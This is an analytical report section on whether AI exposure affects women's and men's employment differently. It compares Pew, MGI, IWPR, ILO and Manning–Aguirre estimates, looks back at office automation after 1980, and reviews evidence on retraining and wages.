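The nonpartisan Pew Research Center published the most direct employment evidence on gender in October 2026. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026.

Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much generative AI could perform or assist with their important tasks. A local news story, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), lists scores of 0.70 for construction laborers, 1.14 for home health aides, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.10 for software developers. Pew then compared men's and women's employment growth within each occupation and estimated how growth varied with the score.

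| Workers | Men: change per one-point rise in exposure | Women: change per one-point rise in exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

These figures describe how growth changes along the scale, so 6.3 percent is not the growth in men's employment in exposed jobs. In Smith's model, men's employment fell by 4.9 percent at a score of 0 and rose by 17.8 percent at 3.5. Women's employment barely changed, from −0.1 to +0.5 percent, so women did better than men in the least exposed occupations. Total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 9.3 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already destroyed large numbers of jobs there.

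Women without degrees lost ground as exposure rose and graduates barely gained, yet the result for all women is slightly positive. A likely explanation is that more women now have degrees and graduates hold a growing share of exposed jobs. If so, part of the decline among women without degrees reflects graduates taking those jobs rather than the jobs disappearing.

Pew's result also casts doubt on MGI's assumption that each occupation keeps its present mix of women and men. If the mix stayed fixed, men's and women's employment would grow at the same rate in every occupation, and Pew would have found no gap. For an occupation with a score of 3 that began with 100 men and 100 women, Smith's model implies about 114 men and 100 women in the later period, so women's share falls from 50 to 47 percent.

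The Pew analysis therefore points in the same direction as MGI's ratio of 1.5, but it measures a gap within occupations, while MGI's ratio measures one between them. If women also lose clerical jobs faster than men in the same jobs, 1.5 is too low. The gains for men without degrees involve few people, however, so a large percentage can reflect a small change. For example, an increase from ten male receptionists to 11 would count as 10 percent growth. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, noted that most men without degrees work in less exposed jobs such as trucking and construction.

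In *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung suggest some possible reasons why women and men in the same occupation might fare differently: women use generative AI less, have less time to learn it because of unpaid care work, and get less credit for competence when they do use it. Pew did not test these explanations.

Pew's comparison also cannot establish that AI caused the gap. Its exposure score measures what AI could do, not whether employers use it, and the earlier period ended three years before ChatGPT was released. Anything that happened in between could have contributed, including the pandemic and the spread of remote work. The evidence that AI was the cause would be stronger if the gap had opened only after 2022, and mainly at employers that had adopted AI. Smith calls the results "early signs" and thinks it is too early to tell whether AI will add or remove jobs in the long run.

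A gap in exposed occupations can also exist alongside a good job market for women overall. *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* (Arshad, September 2026) reported that women accounted for nearly all American job growth as men left the labor force.

### Estimates by other methods

Figures published four years earlier by the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR), a Washington think tank, give a gender ratio close to MGI's. IWPR's *Women, Automation, and the Future of Work* (2019) reports that women make up 47 percent of the workforce but 58 percent of workers in the occupations at highest risk, those with at least a 90 percent likelihood of automation. Applying the calculation that produces MGI's ratio to these shares gives (0.58 ÷ 0.47) ÷ (0.42 ÷ 0.53), or about 1.6.

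IWPR also found women overrepresented in the safest jobs, such as childcare, elder care and teaching. Women can therefore hold most of the highest-risk jobs and still have a slightly lower average risk than men. Cortes and Pan (2019), in *Gender, occupational segregation, and automation*, applied a widely used set of automation probabilities to the jobs people held in 2017 and found an average of 0.50 for men and 0.48 for women.

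The gap between women and men in the highest-risk jobs is wider for generative AI alone. UN News (2025) reported that an index by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Polish research institute NASK put 9.6 percent of women's employment in high-income countries in the highest-risk category. The figure for men was 3.5 percent, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 the ILO reported that 16 percent of female-dominated occupations were in the highest exposure categories, compared with 3 percent of male-dominated ones. The 2026 comparison counts occupations regardless of how many people work in them, so it doesn't give the ratio of women's risk to men's.

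Recent American research also considers how easily workers could find other work. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) ranked 356 occupations by four equally weighted characteristics: workers' savings after unsecured debts, how well their skills transfer to other jobs (with more weight on growing ones), how dense their local labor markets are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over.

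Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter for adaptability. About five million of those 6.1 million were general office clerks, medical secretaries, or other secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal and executive work. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that women make up about 86 percent of the 6.1 million. If women are 47 percent of all workers, they are roughly seven times as likely as men to be in this group.

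| Estimate | Workers counted | Women's likelihood relative to men's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2023 | Americans projected to need a new occupation by 2030 | 1.5 |
| IWPR, 2019 | Americans in occupations with at least a 90% likelihood of automation | 1.6 |
| ILO and NASK, 2025 | Workers in high-income countries in the jobs at highest risk from generative AI | 2.7 |
| Manning and colleagues, 2026 | Americans in highly exposed occupations with low capacity to adapt | about 7 |

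The ratios differ mostly because they cover different groups of workers, and the ratio is higher when the group is more heavily clerical. MGI's group includes cashiers, factory workers and anyone else in a shrinking occupation, while the 6.1 million are nearly all in office jobs.

The four estimates agree on direction, but they are not fully independent. All four combine a rating of occupations with data on who holds those jobs now, so they all assume that the mix of workers in each occupation stays fixed. They do confirm that clerical work ranks high on several different measures of automation. Mark Muro of Brookings, a co-author of the 2026 study, said in CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* that the result reflected "what women do in the economy rather than what they are." The gap Pew found within occupations suggests this may not be the whole explanation.

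Manning and colleagues also warn that their index is based on research into fairly isolated job losses. When several related occupations shrink at once, the number of openings may matter more than a worker's savings or skills. MGI projects such a decline across office support jobs, so the index may overstate the prospects of a secretary whose most likely next job is also disappearing.

### What happened after 1980

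In an earlier wave of office automation, women on the whole fared better than their concentration in routine jobs suggested they would. Cortes and Pan ranked occupations by how much of the work consisted of routine tasks, which computers can perform by following set rules. In 1980, 44 percent of working women and 26 percent of working men were in the most routine third. Women were therefore 1.7 times as likely as men to be in these occupations, a slightly higher ratio than MGI's for 2030.

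By 2017 the gender gap in routine work had narrowed by about 85 percent. Women had left clerical and machine-operating jobs in large numbers, mostly for management-related and medical professions. Men had moved less, and more of them had gone into low-paid services. Cortes and Pan cautioned that these trends did not prove automation was responsible. Women left clerical work faster than its tasks alone would predict, and barriers to other careers were falling at the same time.

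A later study, *Automation and Gender* (Cortés, Feng and colleagues, 2023), came closer to isolating the cause. It compared 722 local labor markets with different shares of routine jobs. Because recent local changes might affect both those shares and women's careers, it used only the part of each area's share predicted by its 1950 industries. Women in areas more exposed to automation were more likely than men to leave routine work over the following decade and to enter professional and technical jobs. In the study's preferred estimates, the effect on professional employment was almost twice as large for women as for men. The same areas had not become more integrated by gender between 1950 and 1980, before computers spread, so a long-standing local trend is an unlikely explanation.

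This history makes the fixed-mix assumption less reliable over several decades, but much less so over eight years. Cortés and colleagues used a standard segregation index, the share of women or men who would have to change occupations for both to be distributed the same way. It fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points per decade from 1980 to 2017. The decline was about one point per decade larger in areas with many routine jobs than in areas with relatively few. Since the index was still just above 50 percent in 2009, the mix of women and men in most occupations probably won't change enough by 2030 to overturn MGI's ratio.

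The history is mainly useful for understanding what job transitions mean for workers. An analyst in 1980 who correctly forecast that more women than men would leave routine jobs would have been wrong to conclude that women would end up worse off.

### Can clerical workers without degrees do the same now?

Much of women's earlier move away from routine work came from young women who never became secretaries. Cortés and colleagues found changes among both existing workers and new entrants, but the changes were somewhat larger among new entrants. Younger women in exposed areas were also especially likely to finish college. But Cortes and Pan attributed more of women's move away from routine work to changes within education groups than to rising education.

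The outlook now seems worse for a clerical worker without a degree. In Pew's figures, women with a high school education or less lost ground in exposed occupations, while men with the same education gained. Manning and Aguirre rank secretaries and administrative assistants outside specialist fields at the 14th percentile for capacity to adapt, and general office clerks at the 22nd. Ramírez and colleagues projected that about 60 percent of growing employment would be in the two highest wage quintiles, where the jobs are attractive for people who can get the credentials.

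Retraining seems to pay off for workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs. An NBER working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) found that their returns from training were high, although 25 percent lower than those of workers from less exposed jobs. Returns were 29 percent lower for those who trained for AI-intensive occupations than for those who chose more general training. The gains came mainly from recent years, when employers were short of workers, so returns could be much lower in a weak job market.

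In the 1980s computers took over routine office tasks and made many professionals more valuable, whereas generative AI can also do some of the professionals' work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in payroll records up to September 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after accounting for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable. If mostly young people took the old route into professional work, a shortage of entry-level jobs could make that route harder even for graduates.

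Cortes and Pan expected the next wave of automation to be harder on men than on women. One of their reasons, women's growing lead in education, still holds. Another was that computers were poor at tasks involving human interaction, but chatbots have weakened that argument, particularly for customer service. Finding work outside clerical jobs is probably much harder for a 55-year-old secretary than for a 20-year-old who would once have become one.

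### Why do exposure studies point to higher earners?

On July 26, 2023, the day news outlets began reporting MGI's 14-fold figure, Pew Research Center published *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* It found that higher-paid and college-educated workers were more exposed, which looked like the opposite of MGI's result. Manning and Aguirre's review of the research also found that exposure is consistently highest in well-paid occupations that require education beyond high school.

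Both results can be right because they measure different things. An exposure score estimates how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. The job transitions MGI projects result from falling demand for a whole occupation, whatever the cause. A lawyer may use a language model for research and drafting and still have plenty of clients, especially if cheaper legal work attracts more of them. A language model can do little of a cashier's job, but self-checkout machines and online stores can replace much of it.

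The two approaches give similar results for clerical work. Manning and Aguirre gave administrative support occupations the highest average exposure of any major group, 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.400 for professional and managerial jobs. High exposure is common among modestly paid office workers as well as professionals. The results differ mainly for cashiers, kitchen staff and other low-paid workers whose jobs are mostly physical or face to face.

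IWPR's 2019 work, which covered automation more broadly, partly supports the wage pattern, but more for men than for women. The occupations most at risk for men had the lowest earnings, while women also faced considerable risk in better-paid occupations. MGI did not publish its wage ratios separately for women and men, so readers can't tell from them whether the 14-fold gap is also larger for men.

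There is little evidence since 2023 on how AI's effects differ by pay level. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, classified 321 occupations using records of how people use the AI model Claude. It then compared changes in high-use occupations with changes in other occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth in high-use occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent among service workers, with no significant effect among top earners.

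They detected no effect on employment. If their results are right, low-paid workers are bearing a larger share of the harm from AI, but it is affecting their pay rather than forcing them to change occupations. The figures for service workers deserve particular caution because few service jobs involve heavy chatbot use, so the estimate probably rests on a small number of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with employers adjusting the number of workers much more than pay. Age may explain part of the difference. A fall in hiring of 22-year-olds can easily be too small to show in an occupation's total employment, which is what Edlich and Slok studied. The two papers also measure AI exposure differently. Neither tests MGI's wage finding directly, since that would require comparing how often workers in each pay band have to leave their occupations.

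Pew's figures by education, a rough substitute for pay, don't show a uniform disadvantage for low earners. Among people with at most a high school diploma, women's employment fell as exposure rose, while men's increased. A single ratio for low-wage workers could hide that difference.

### Are the projected declines happening?

MGI's projections run from 2022 to 2030, so 2026 is the halfway point. If employment changed by the same percentage each year, the declines by now would be as follows.

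| Occupational group | MGI projection, 2022–30 | Change by 2026 at a constant rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office support | −18% | −9% |
| Customer service and sales | −13% | −7% |
| Food services | −2% | −1% |

A smaller decline by 2026 wouldn't necessarily refute the projection, because employers may adopt automation slowly at first and faster later. A 1 percent fall in food services would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in restaurant demand.

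These figures are hard to compare with Bureau of Labor Statistics data. A loss of 3.7 million office support jobs, or 18 percent, implies that MGI started from about 20.6 million in 2022. Manning and Aguirre, using the bureau's 2024 employer survey, counted 17.8 million administrative support workers. Taken at face value, the two totals would mean a drop of 14 percent in two years, almost three times the projected pace. Sales would show a similar drop, from about 15.4 million to 13.1 million.

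Differences in coverage probably account for much of both drops. MGI's totals include self-employed people, whom the employer survey leaves out. Manning and Aguirre also excluded some occupations for lack of data. The categories may not match either. The bureau classifies customer service representatives as office and administrative support, while MGI has a separate "customer service and sales" group. The two sets of totals therefore can't show whether the projected declines are on schedule.

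The employer survey also reflects sudden changes slowly, because each year's estimates pool about three years of responses. The household survey that Pew used is more current and includes the self-employed, so it matches MGI's totals better, but its smaller sample makes figures for individual occupations less precise. A fair test would be to sort the household survey's occupations into MGI's groups and compare 2022 with 2026, using the same definitions in both years.
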